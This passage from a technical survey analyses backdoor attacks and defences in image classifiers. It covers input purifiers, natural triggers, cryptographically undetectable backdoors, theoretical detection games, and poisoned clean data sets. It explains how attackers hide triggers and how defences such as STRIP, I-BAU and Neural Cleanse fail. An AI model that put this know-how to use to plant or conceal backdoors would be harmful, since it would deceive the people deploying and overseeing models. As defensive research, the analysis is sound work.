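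These figures assume that the model has a backdoor, which the defender usually doesn't know. If there is only a 5% chance of one, the average share of triggered inputs cannot exceed 5%, and VIF cannot raise average accuracy. If a successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, VIF is worth using when triggers appear in at least 1.8% of a backdoored model's inputs.

The accuracy loss c is also an average over classes, so it can hide a large loss in one class, as Song and colleagues found for repaired models. VIF's 7.67-point loss could come entirely from one of the ten classes, which would then lose 76.7 points. If g stayed the same, the break-even share for that class would be above 50%.

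Finally, the attacker decides how often to use the trigger and may need it only once. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, the same CIFAR-10 figures imply that VIF is worth using only when a successful attack does at least as much harm as about 880 ordinary errors.

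## Whether the defender can know which inputs are benign

A purifier that altered only triggered inputs would not lower clean accuracy. But inputs arrive without labels, and the defender can't rely on the model's output to identify triggered ones, because the attacker chose that output. With clean images, the defender can measure how often a test flags benign inputs by mistake, but not how often it misses triggered inputs, since clean images don't contain the trigger. STRIP, for example, sets its threshold using only clean images, which could not show that it would miss most input-aware and WaNet triggers.

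### Triggers that are ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains cat ears", so "contains the trigger" is a feature too.

In one example, the attacker pastes computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. Every altered picture still shows a cat, but a network trained on them becomes more likely to classify a picture of something else as "cat" if it contains a hat. In another example, nobody alters the training data. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make an ordinary classifier label it "tennis ball".

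A tennis ball used as a trigger is the harder case for a purifier. Erasing the ball restores the right label if an attacker added it, but ruins the picture if the ball is its subject. To tell the two apart, the defender would need the picture's true label, which is what they are trying to find out.

Some triggers don't resemble natural content. A defender who assumes that photographs don't contain patches of random pixels can notice such a patch, but an attacker who knows about this assumption can choose a hat as the trigger instead. Khaddaj and colleagues find that every existing defence they examine relies on an assumption of this kind, and they identify a way for each assumption to fail. For instance, some defences rely on poisoned examples forming a separate cluster in the model's features, but attackers have built triggers that avoid producing one.

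Their own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They define the strength of a feature φ as

s_φ(k) = g_φ(k + 1) − g_φ(k)

Here g_φ(k) is the average model output on held-out examples with the feature, after training on data that includes k other examples with it. A feature is strong if one more example changes the output a lot. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger than every other feature with equally many examples. The argument for it is that a backdoor works only if the output rises steeply at some point as poisoned examples are added. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and the defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's trigger instead.

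Khaddaj and colleagues tested the assumption on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models for each. They scored how well feature strength separated poisoned from clean examples, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Seven versions scored between 97.0 and 99.9, but one scored 60.9. In that version 5% of the data was poisoned, and each model was trained on a random half of the data, which already contained so many triggers that adding more made no difference. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the score to 99.34. They could see the problem because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a defender would not know this.

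The method also finds poisoned training examples, not triggered test inputs.

### Natural triggers in models that nobody attacked

There are other cases like the tennis ball. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 normally trained models and used optimisation to search for triggers no larger than those of known attacks. They found 315, with at least one in every model. On one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the chosen label 93.82% of the time. On a film review classifier, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

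Some triggers in the total are less surprising. One kind mixes in half of a picture from another class, and Tao and colleagues expected that to change the label. Warps like WaNet's worked only 31.50% of the time on average across 20 CIFAR-10 models. But small patches, the triggers that most purifiers try to remove, averaged 88.31% on the same models.

Tao and colleagues attribute natural triggers mainly to the training data. Triggers they built using three CIFAR-10 models mostly worked on five others with different designs, usually more than 70% of the time, presumably because the models had learned the same superficial cues from the same images.

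Natural triggers are also hard to detect at test time. Tao and colleagues tested STRIP on patch-like natural triggers in 20 ImageNet models, with STRIP set to reject 1% of benign images. It missed at least a fifth of the triggered images on 17 of the models. They explain that a natural trigger consists of features the model uses for ordinary pictures, so when STRIP blends in another picture, similar features in that picture compete with the trigger, which does not happen with a planted patch.

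Natural triggers also cause false alarms. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean ImageNet model that classifies 78% of hummingbird images as juncos when a small patch showing a junco's eye and beak is added. In one round of TrojAI, a competition to identify backdoored models, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. In one case, two classes of artificial road sign were blue octagons that differed only in a small central symbol. A scanner reconstructed something like the symbol as a trigger and reported a backdoor.

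EX-RAY tries to distinguish injected triggers from natural features of the target class. It finds the neurons that distinguish the victim class from the target class, then the neurons that distinguish victim images with and without the suspected trigger. If the two sets are largely the same, the trigger is probably a natural feature of the target class. This check removed 78 to 100% of one scanner's false alarms, but increased the number of backdoored models the scanner missed by up to 30%. The method needs access to the model's internals and clean examples of every class, and it tests a reconstructed trigger rather than an incoming image.

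Natural triggers are as much of a threat to a purifier's ability to recover the correct label as planted ones. This makes it hard to test whether an input is benign, because the test can't assume that triggers will be unfamiliar to the model.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot reveal

An attacker can also use cryptography to hide a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm can change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. They prove that the bank may have no practical way to detect the backdoor.

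They give three constructions, and what each one hides depends on what the bank can examine. "Anyone" in the table means anyone who has a realistic amount of computing time but not the attacker's secret key.

| Construction | What looks the same | To whom | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signature checker added to any model | The answers of the original and backdoored models | Anyone who can only query the model | One-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
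| A network of random cosines | An honestly trained network and a backdoored one | Anyone, even with the weights and training data | Finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices is hard |
| A network of random ReLU units | An honestly trained network and a backdoored one | Anyone, even with the weights and training data | Finding a hidden, fully connected group in a random graph is hard |

The signature checker relies on a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature, and adds a checker that overrides the classifier's output when the signature is valid. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, and nobody can make one without the secret key, so a defender who lacks the key cannot find an input on which the original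 and backdoored models differ by querying them.

The cosine network computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

The honest algorithm draws each gᵢ from a normal distribution and then learns the weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the same algorithm on the same data, but draws each gᵢ from a distribution with a secret direction. Adding the secret key to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which flips its sign and so changes the classification. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving the lattice problem.

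The two constructions that remain undetected under full inspection apply only to networks with one hidden layer of random features. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could persist through the further training that most networks receive. The signature checker works with any model, but they do not try to hide it from someone reading the code.

### Hiding a backdoor is not the same as hiding a trigger

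These proofs concern the model as examined before any attack, so they don't rule out recognising a triggered input when it arrives. A defender who found the signature checker could run it on each input and reject those with valid signatures, even though finding such an input in advance is infeasible. With the cosine network, the attacker adds the same key every time, so anyone who had the same image with and without the trigger could subtract one from the other to recover the key, but a defender normally sees only the triggered version.

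A trigger that is hard to find may also be easy to destroy. In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built the signature backdoor for image classifiers, hiding the message and signature in the lowest bits of the pixel values. This invisible change cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.26% to 0.80%. But when they embedded the signature in the wrong place, accuracy was 92.29%, and they report that even one wrong pixel disables the trigger. Almost any purifier in this report would change those bits, even if the defender never learned that the backdoor existed.

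An attacker who expected a purifier could make the trigger sturdier with error-correcting codes, which Goldwasser and colleagues note would let the signature survive small disturbances. They also propose a defence that needs no detection, which averages the model's outputs over random points around each input. Two inputs closer together than a chosen distance σ then receive nearly the same output, however the attacker built the model, so a trigger that moves the input much less than σ has little effect. But the defender has to guess how far the trigger moves an input, an attacker who knows σ can use a trigger that moves inputs further, and a larger σ makes the model less accurate.

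### When a defender can recognise a triggered input

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study detection at the moment an input arrives. They describe it as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks one input x* from that distribution. This is the triggered input.
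3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x* but may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to decide which.

The random choice in step 2 makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could start with a function that had an odd output at x* and remove that output to make f*. Then f would look like the backdoored version, and the defender could only guess. Real attackers choose their triggers, so the results don't apply directly to the attacks in earlier sections.

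The general defence learns a replacement from the suspect function's answers. The defender draws a batch of random inputs, labels them with the suspect function, and uses them to predict the label of the questionable input. Each batch is small enough to have at least an 80% chance of containing no input whose answer the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with many batches and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the function's answer for the questionable input.

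If the backdoor changes one answer in 10,000, each batch holds about 2,000 inputs, and the proof limits the chance of a wrong decision to about 3d/2,000, where d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With d = 10, the limit is 1.5%. Once d passes about 330, the limit exceeds 50%, so the guarantee is no better than random guessing. Christiano and colleagues also prove that no other strategy can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Large neural networks have VC dimensions far above 330, so the guarantee would cover them only if the backdoor affected an extremely small share of inputs.

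That defence can take an impractically long time. For defenders with limited computing time, the results depend on the class of functions:

- A defender can efficiently protect any class that is efficiently learnable from random examples, provided ε is small enough.
- For decision trees of moderate size with all inputs equally likely, the defender needs only one evaluation of the tree.
- For general circuits of moderate size, no efficient defence exists if one-way functions exist and it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code gives away nothing useful.

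The decision-tree defence counts the splits an input passes through before it reaches a leaf. A backdoor that affects few inputs must be at the end of a long path. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of random inputs pass through 20 or more splits, so a long path is a good warning sign of a backdoor.

Neural networks are general circuits, so the negative result is the relevant one. It shows that an attacker could build some circuits whose triggered inputs no efficient defender would recognise, even with the full code, but it doesn't show that ordinary poisoning produces such circuits.

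### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, do not rely on detection. They compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm when there are none. The defender only needs to query the model, but must first confirm on random labelled examples that the model is accurate on average. The goal is to give essentially the same answer whichever accurate model the attacker supplied.

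Their results cover three kinds of task, defined by the true labels and not by the suspect model:

- The labels are close to a linear function, and the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region.
- The labels are close to a polynomial of limited degree, with inputs spread in the same way.
- The labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function of inputs that are each +1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products of them, and in a Fourier-heavy function no weight is small unless it is zero. Shallow decision trees are an example.

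In the linear case, the defender can estimate the correct output at a suspicious input x* without running the model on it. They run the model on two other points on a line through x*, chosen so that each point on its own is a uniformly random input. The attacker can't have corrupted the outputs for many random inputs without lowering the model's accuracy, so both outputs are probably correct. Suppose the points lie 2 and 3 units from x* in the same direction, and the outputs are 7 and 9. The output rises by 2 per unit, so at x* it should be 7 − 2 × 2 = 3. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the estimates. Polynomials of higher degree need more points on each line.

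In the Fourier-heavy case, the defender builds a whole clean model. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which products have large weights, and a few corrupted answers can't change that result. The defender then estimates the weights from clean labelled data.

Defences that average over nearby points, such as smoothing, lack this protection. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt every input in a small neighbourhood of x* without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. Purifiers have the same weakness, because they also give the model an input close to the suspicious one.

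The guarantee requires the model to be very accurate already. In the basic linear method, the model's usual error has to be 20n times smaller than the error guaranteed afterwards, where n is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the factor would be 61,440. A more elaborate method reduces this loss of accuracy if the noise in the true labels is harmless. In any case, natural photographs don't fill a region evenly, and their labels are not a simple function of the pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the defender needs the labels to have some structure. If the labels could follow any pattern, querying the suspect model would teach the defender no more than collecting a similar number of labelled examples and training from scratch.

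### Rare triggers and false alarms

Practical tests have no such guarantees, and even one with low error rates can be wrong about most of the inputs it flags. If a share π of inputs carry triggers, the chance that a flagged input is really triggered is

π(1 − miss rate) / [π(1 − miss rate) + (1 − π)(false positive rate)]

On CIFAR-10, filtering then contrasting with the variational filter had a false positive rate of 10.63% and a miss rate of 3.67% against the input-aware attack. If one input in 1,000 is triggered, then out of a million inputs the test flags about 963 of the 1,000 triggered ones. It also flags about 106,200 of the 999,000 benign ones, or about 110 for each triggered input it flags.

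The same defence did much better on GTSRB, where Do and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.53% and a miss rate of 0.37%. The table gives the chance that a flagged input contains a trigger.

| Share of inputs with triggers | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 8.4% | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 1.8% |

Passing the test is more informative than being flagged. If one input in 1,000 is triggered, only about one in 24,000 of the CIFAR-10 inputs that pass is triggered. But the defence refuses to label flagged images, and a person reviewing them would look at about 111 for each triggered one.

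For half of the flags on CIFAR-10 to be correct at this attack rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. That rate would be hard to confirm with the 3,000 test images that Do and colleagues used, because it amounts to only three false positives.

The defender also can't tell from the number of flags whether an attack is under way. The test flags 10.63% of CIFAR-10 images when none are triggered and 10.72% when one in 1,000 is. An estimate of the normal rate from 3,000 clean images has a standard error of about 0.56 percentage points, more than six times the difference. The defender therefore can't use the flags to estimate π, and without π they can't work out how far to trust the flags. Applying the break-even share for filtering every input also requires π.

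## Whether the clean data is clean and representative

Almost every purifier relies on images, or on a trained network, that the defender trusts without being able to check them fully. That trust can fail in three ways:

- The clean set contains triggered images.
- The clean set doesn't resemble the inputs that users send.
- A purifier that someone else trained comes from a dishonest or careless source.

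A trigger can easily get into the clean set. The supplier of a backdoored model may also supply the validation images. A defender may set aside part of a training set without knowing it is poisoned, or collect images from live traffic that already includes attacks.

### Defences with a contaminated clean set

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) puts a few poisoned examples into the clean sets of five defences. The first four rows of the table cover the standard patch attack, and the last covers training data with 20% random wrong labels.

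| Defence | Task and measure | Poisoned examples | Result without them | Result with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Finding poisoned images (% found) | 1 in 100 | 99.95 | 3.11 |
| MNTD | Spotting backdoored models (score, 50 is chance) | 10 in 1,000 | 99.92 | 62.78 |
| Neural Cleanse | Repairing a GTSRB model (attack success, %) | 30 in 1,000 | 18.83 | 62.67 |
| I-BAU | Repairing a GTSRB model (attack success, %) | 8 in 1,000 | 12.58 | 81.82 |
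| MW-Net | Training despite wrong labels (accuracy, %) | 20 in 100 | 91.18 | 81.84 |

A single poisoned image made the frequency detector much worse than guessing, which would find half of the poisoned images. Some defences are less fragile than others. Zeng and colleagues write that performance collapses when less than 1% of the points are poisoned, but only I-BAU's set was below 1%. MW-Net's set had 20% wrong labels, and MW-Net still did better than training with no defence, which gave 69.99%.

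Zeng and colleagues explain why the two repair methods, Neural Cleanse and I-BAU, fail when the clean set contains poisoned examples. Both methods paste a reconstructed trigger onto some of the clean images and fine-tune the model to label them correctly, which is meant to remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples in the same set restores it. I-BAU pastes the trigger onto fewer images than Neural Cleanse does, so it takes fewer poisoned examples to undo its repair.

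None of the five defences is a test-time purifier.

### Checking the images by hand

Zeng and colleagues also recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. Each inspector looked for poisoned images in a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of which carried one of 16 attacks. When the attacker had changed both the image and its label, as in the standard patch attack, inspectors missed 10.8% of the poisoned images on average. When the attacker had altered the image slightly and left a correct label, they missed more than 86%, compared with the 90% they would miss by flagging a tenth of the images at random. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and people might do better with larger ones, which the study didn't include.

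The inspectors also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images. At these error rates, 1,000 images that passed inspection would include about 13 poisoned ones if the attacker had changed the labels, more than the eight that defeated I-BAU. If the labels were correct, about 95 would be poisoned, compared with 100 without inspection.

Automatic outlier tests were no more reliable. Zeng and colleagues tried five, one of which reconstructs a typical example of each class from the trained model and keeps the images closest to it. In a class where a tenth of the images were poisoned with an attack called Narcissus, all 100 images this test selected were poisoned.

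### What contamination would do to a purifier

We mostly have to infer the effects of contaminated data on a purifier from its training loss. A plain autoencoder learns to reproduce its training images, so if some of them contain the trigger, it may learn to reproduce the trigger too.

The label term in Do and colleagues' filters could make this worse. Suppose the clean set contains a dog image with the trigger and the attacker's label, "aeroplane". If the filter keeps the trigger, the model might give "aeroplane" a probability of 0.99, which makes the label term 0.01. Removing the trigger might lower the probability to 0.01 and raise the term to 4.6, so training would push the filter to preserve the trigger.

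The information penalty in Do and colleagues' variational filter would do little to prevent this. The encoder could mark the trigger's presence by shifting one number in the code by 3, which would raise the KL divergence by 4.5. They weight that term by 0.003, so the shift would add only 0.0135 to the loss, far less than the 4.6 it would remove.

If the same picture were correctly labelled "dog", the label term would be large as long as the trigger survived, so training would push the filter to remove the trigger. But the reconstruction term would still favour copying it. In a clean-label attack, the labels are already correct, because the attacker poisons only pictures that belong to the target class.

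Correct labels wouldn't help REFINE, because its pseudo-labels come from the suspect model, which classifies a triggered dog as an "aeroplane". The U-Net then learns to transform triggered images so that the shuffled output decodes to "aeroplane", and the second loss term pulls them towards the real aeroplanes. The shuffle doesn't prevent this, because the U-Net is trained with it in place. REFINE could therefore learn its own backdoor, activated by the original trigger.

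Triggered images in the clean set can also make a detection threshold useless. STRIP sets its threshold from the mean and spread of the entropies in the clean set. Triggered images have entropies near zero, so including some lowers the mean and widens the spread. With the figures from STRIP's MNIST test, the threshold for a nominal 1% false positive rate drops below zero once triggered images make up about 4% of the set. Entropy cannot be negative, so STRIP would then flag nothing.

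#### Generative purifiers that tolerate some poison

Direct tests are more encouraging. Zhou and colleagues report that DataElixir, which they used to clean training sets, stayed effective even with a diffusion model trained on poisoned data. Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, report that their purifiers remain highly effective when the generative model's own training data is poisoned or comes from a noticeably different distribution. They use a diffusion model, an energy-based model, or both. An energy-based model learns a function G that is low for natural-looking images and high for others. Purification moves an image x downhill in small, noisy steps:

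x ← x − Δ∇G(x) + √(2Δ) ε

Here Δ is the step size, ∇G(x) is the direction in which the energy rises fastest, and ε is fresh random noise. Poisoned images started with clearly higher energy than clean ones. After about 150 steps, a purified image was closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version.

Bhat and colleagues tested faint perturbations rather than patches. The perturbations were typically limited to 8 or 16 brightness levels out of 255, and in two of the main attacks every poisoned image had its own. A generative model is unlikely to learn a faint pattern that never repeats. An identical patch on hundreds of images should be much easier to learn, so a purifier trained on patched images might not work as well. They also purified images before training a classifier, so their purifier never had to disable a backdoor that a model had already learned.

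*PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) pursues the same goal with a network that rebuilds each image in a single pass from a fixed set of image parts, called a codebook. Poisoning succeeded at most 1.64% of the time, accuracy on clean images was 91 to 95%, and the method ran 50 times faster than diffusion. A codebook is safe only if its entries can't represent the trigger, which is harder to guarantee if the data used to build it contained the trigger.

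### Selecting a clean subset

A defender who has only untrusted data can try to extract a clean part of it. Zeng and colleagues' method, Meta-Sift, looks for the subset B that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ L(θ(B), zᵢ), over all examples zᵢ outside B

θ(B) stands for the weights of a model trained on B, and L is its loss. A model trained only on clean pictures has no reason to label a triggered dog "aeroplane", so its loss is high when the poisoned examples are all outside B. Trying every subset is impossible. Meta-Sift instead gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights by gradient methods, and averages the results of several networks on randomly altered copies of the images.

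Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images under each of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, and none of them were poisoned. I-BAU cut attack success to 10.65% with a set that Meta-Sift had selected from poisoned GTSRB data, slightly better than the 12.58% with a set known to be clean. Attack success was 96.55% with a random selection from the same poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues also simulated two attackers who knew the method and adjusted their poisoned images to receive higher weights, but neither got any into the selected 1,000.

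Meta-Sift assumes that poisoned examples are a minority in each class, and it is reliable only when selecting up to about 5% of the dataset, or about 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Do and colleagues' filters lost little accuracy with a set that size if they trained for long enough, but REFINE's accuracy was already below 80% with 5,000 images. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Meta-Sift tends to select unusually consistent images, which seems to help model repair. However, removing poisoned examples this way could make the set less representative, and a filter trained on it might do worse on unusual inputs.

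#### Using CLIP as a second opinion

In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give every training image two scores, both −log p(y | x), where y is the image's label. The first uses CLIP's probabilities, and a high score means that the label doesn't match the picture, which exposes most attacks that change labels. The second uses the suspect model's probabilities early in training, and a very low score means that the model learned the example suspiciously fast, as happens with clean-label triggers. The method keeps only the images outside the worst fifth on each score, around 70% of the data.

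They then gave the kept images to defences that normally need clean data. Against patches and blends, attack success after adversarial neuron pruning was 18.8% with the kept images and 21.4% with a known clean set. After I-BAU, it was 25.7% with the kept images and 16.5% with the clean set. I-BAU did worse with the kept images even though that set was about 14 times larger, which should have helped. Leftover poison may explain this, since I-BAU tolerated very little of it in Zeng and colleagues' test.

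CLIP must be able to classify the task's images to some degree. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits, it classified only 13.4% of images correctly, barely better than guessing among ten classes. One attack on SVHN still succeeded 100% of the time after Xu and colleagues' full defence, which also retrains the model.

The same comparison might help REFINE. If the suspect model labels an image "aeroplane" and CLIP gives that label a very low probability, the defender could drop the image before training the U-Net. Xu and colleagues didn't test this use.

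#### Learning from confirmed poison

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that a careful inspection will turn up some poisoned examples, and that defences waste information by discarding them. By default, SAGE uses 22 verified images from CIFAR-10: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. It compares every other training image with these, using features from a network trained on a separate dataset. The estimated probability that image i is poisoned is

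ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ)

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between image i and verified image j, gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches dominate. Suppose τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to one poisoned example and of 0.7 and 0.6 to two clean ones. The estimate is then about 0.84, and SAGE removes any image that scores at least 0.5.

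SAGE worked very well against attacks that need no trigger at test time. On CIFAR-10 it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average while removing no more than 2% of the training set. Against four clean-label backdoors it was less successful:

| Attack | Attack success, no defence (%) | Attack success after SAGE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 13.1 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 27.2 |
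| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 34.0 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 46.2 |

A model retrained on the cleaned data still learned all four backdoors to some extent, so the data presumably still contained triggers. A purifier trained on it could learn them too.

SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images when Han and colleagues drew its clean examples at random, compared with roughly 200 when they drew them evenly from the classes. They acknowledge that SAGE assumes its verified clean examples really are clean, and that they didn't test what happens if one isn't. A defender who has never caught an attack also has no confirmed poisoned example to start from.

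A smaller set of clean images is more practical to check carefully. If 1% of a source is poisoned, 1,000 random images will contain ten poisoned ones on average, while 20 images will contain none about 82% of the time. *ECLIPSE* (2024) starts with a very small set of clean images to defend against poison meant to ruin a model's overall accuracy. It enlarges the set and trains a diffusion purifier on the result. However, so few images can hardly cover everything users might send.

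### Clean images from a different distribution

In *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several sources of clean data using seven defences that change the model. One was the neural polarizer, a linear filtering layer that Zhu and colleagues insert into a network. Each defence received a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. The table shows the percentage clean accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model with a patch backdoor, before and after Wei and colleagues' correction for mismatched data.

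| Source of the clean set | Fine-tuning | Neural polarizer |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, withheld from training | 88.72 → 89.05 | 87.85 → 88.98 |
| Same dataset, brightness changed | 88.23 → 88.56 | 87.58 → 89.45 |
| Images from a generative model | 86.19 → 87.60 | 87.30 → 88.73 |
| Similar classes from ImageNet | 76.42 → 85.06 | 84.33 → 86.06 |

Before the correction, replacing withheld images with ImageNet ones lowered accuracy on benign inputs by 12.3 points for fine-tuning but only 3.5 for the polarizer. Wei and colleagues explain that methods that change few of the model's parameters are less sensitive to mismatch. Attack success was at most 3.23% in all of these cases, so a defender who checked only attack success would have missed the drop in accuracy.

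Mismatched data can help remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning on images from the model's own training set preserved accuracy best but worked poorly against the blended attack. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images move the weights further from their backdoored values. This advantage wouldn't apply to a filter placed in front of an unchanged model.

#### Aligning the data with the model

A correction called guided input calibration adds a small perturbation to each clean image before the defence uses it. It chooses the perturbation that makes the suspect model most confident in the correct label, changing no pixel by more than 0.1. On Tiny ImageNet, with synthetic images and a stronger form of fine-tuning, it raised clean accuracy from 15.39% to 39.62% for the patch attack. Attack success rose in some tests and fell in others, usually by less than a percentage point.

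Wei and colleagues support the method with a theorem about two-class models. Let φ be the model's features, W the weights of its final layer, and M the largest possible length of a feature vector. If a calibrated image g(x) and a training image x′ both receive probability p for class 1, then

‖φ(g(x)) − φ(x′)‖² ≤ 4M² − (4/‖W‖²) (log((1 − p)/p))²

The bound is correct but can be very loose. With M = 10, ‖W‖ = 1 and p = 0.99, it allows a distance of 17.8, although no two feature vectors can be more than 20 apart. The bound also doesn't require x′ to be clean. A poisoned training image can receive the same high confidence, so only the limit on pixel changes keeps calibrated images from moving towards the trigger. Wei and colleagues inspected the calibrated images and found no sign of this.

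Calibration addresses a slightly different problem from purification. In model repair, the clean set should resemble the model's training data, whereas a filter's clean set should resemble the inputs it will process. If a filter has trained on traffic signs in daylight and users send pictures taken at night, making the daylight pictures more familiar to the model won't help the filter learn to reconstruct dark ones. The most direct remedy is to collect benign images where the system will run, but this again risks collecting triggered ones.

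### Purifiers from an outside supplier

A defender who downloads a trained purifier avoids collecting clean data but has to trust whoever collected it. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that diffusion models used as purifiers can carry backdoors while working normally on inputs without the trigger.

Testing the purifier on ordinary images wouldn't reveal this, for the same reason that such tests don't reveal a backdoor in a classifier. Getting the classifier and the purifier from unrelated suppliers reduces the risk, because an attacker who controls only the classifier can't prepare the purifier for the trigger. But two honest suppliers may have used the same public data. Han and colleagues cite a finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million web images.

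Xu and colleagues replaced CLIP, the trusted component of their defence, with versions that had a patch backdoor. In the hardest case, where CLIP and the suspect model had the same trigger and target class, the retrained model still responded to the trigger at most 0.1% of the time. Its clean accuracy was only half a point lower than when CLIP had a different trigger. The defence held because the suspect model's own score also exposed the patch, a second check that a purifier relying on a single outside network lacks.
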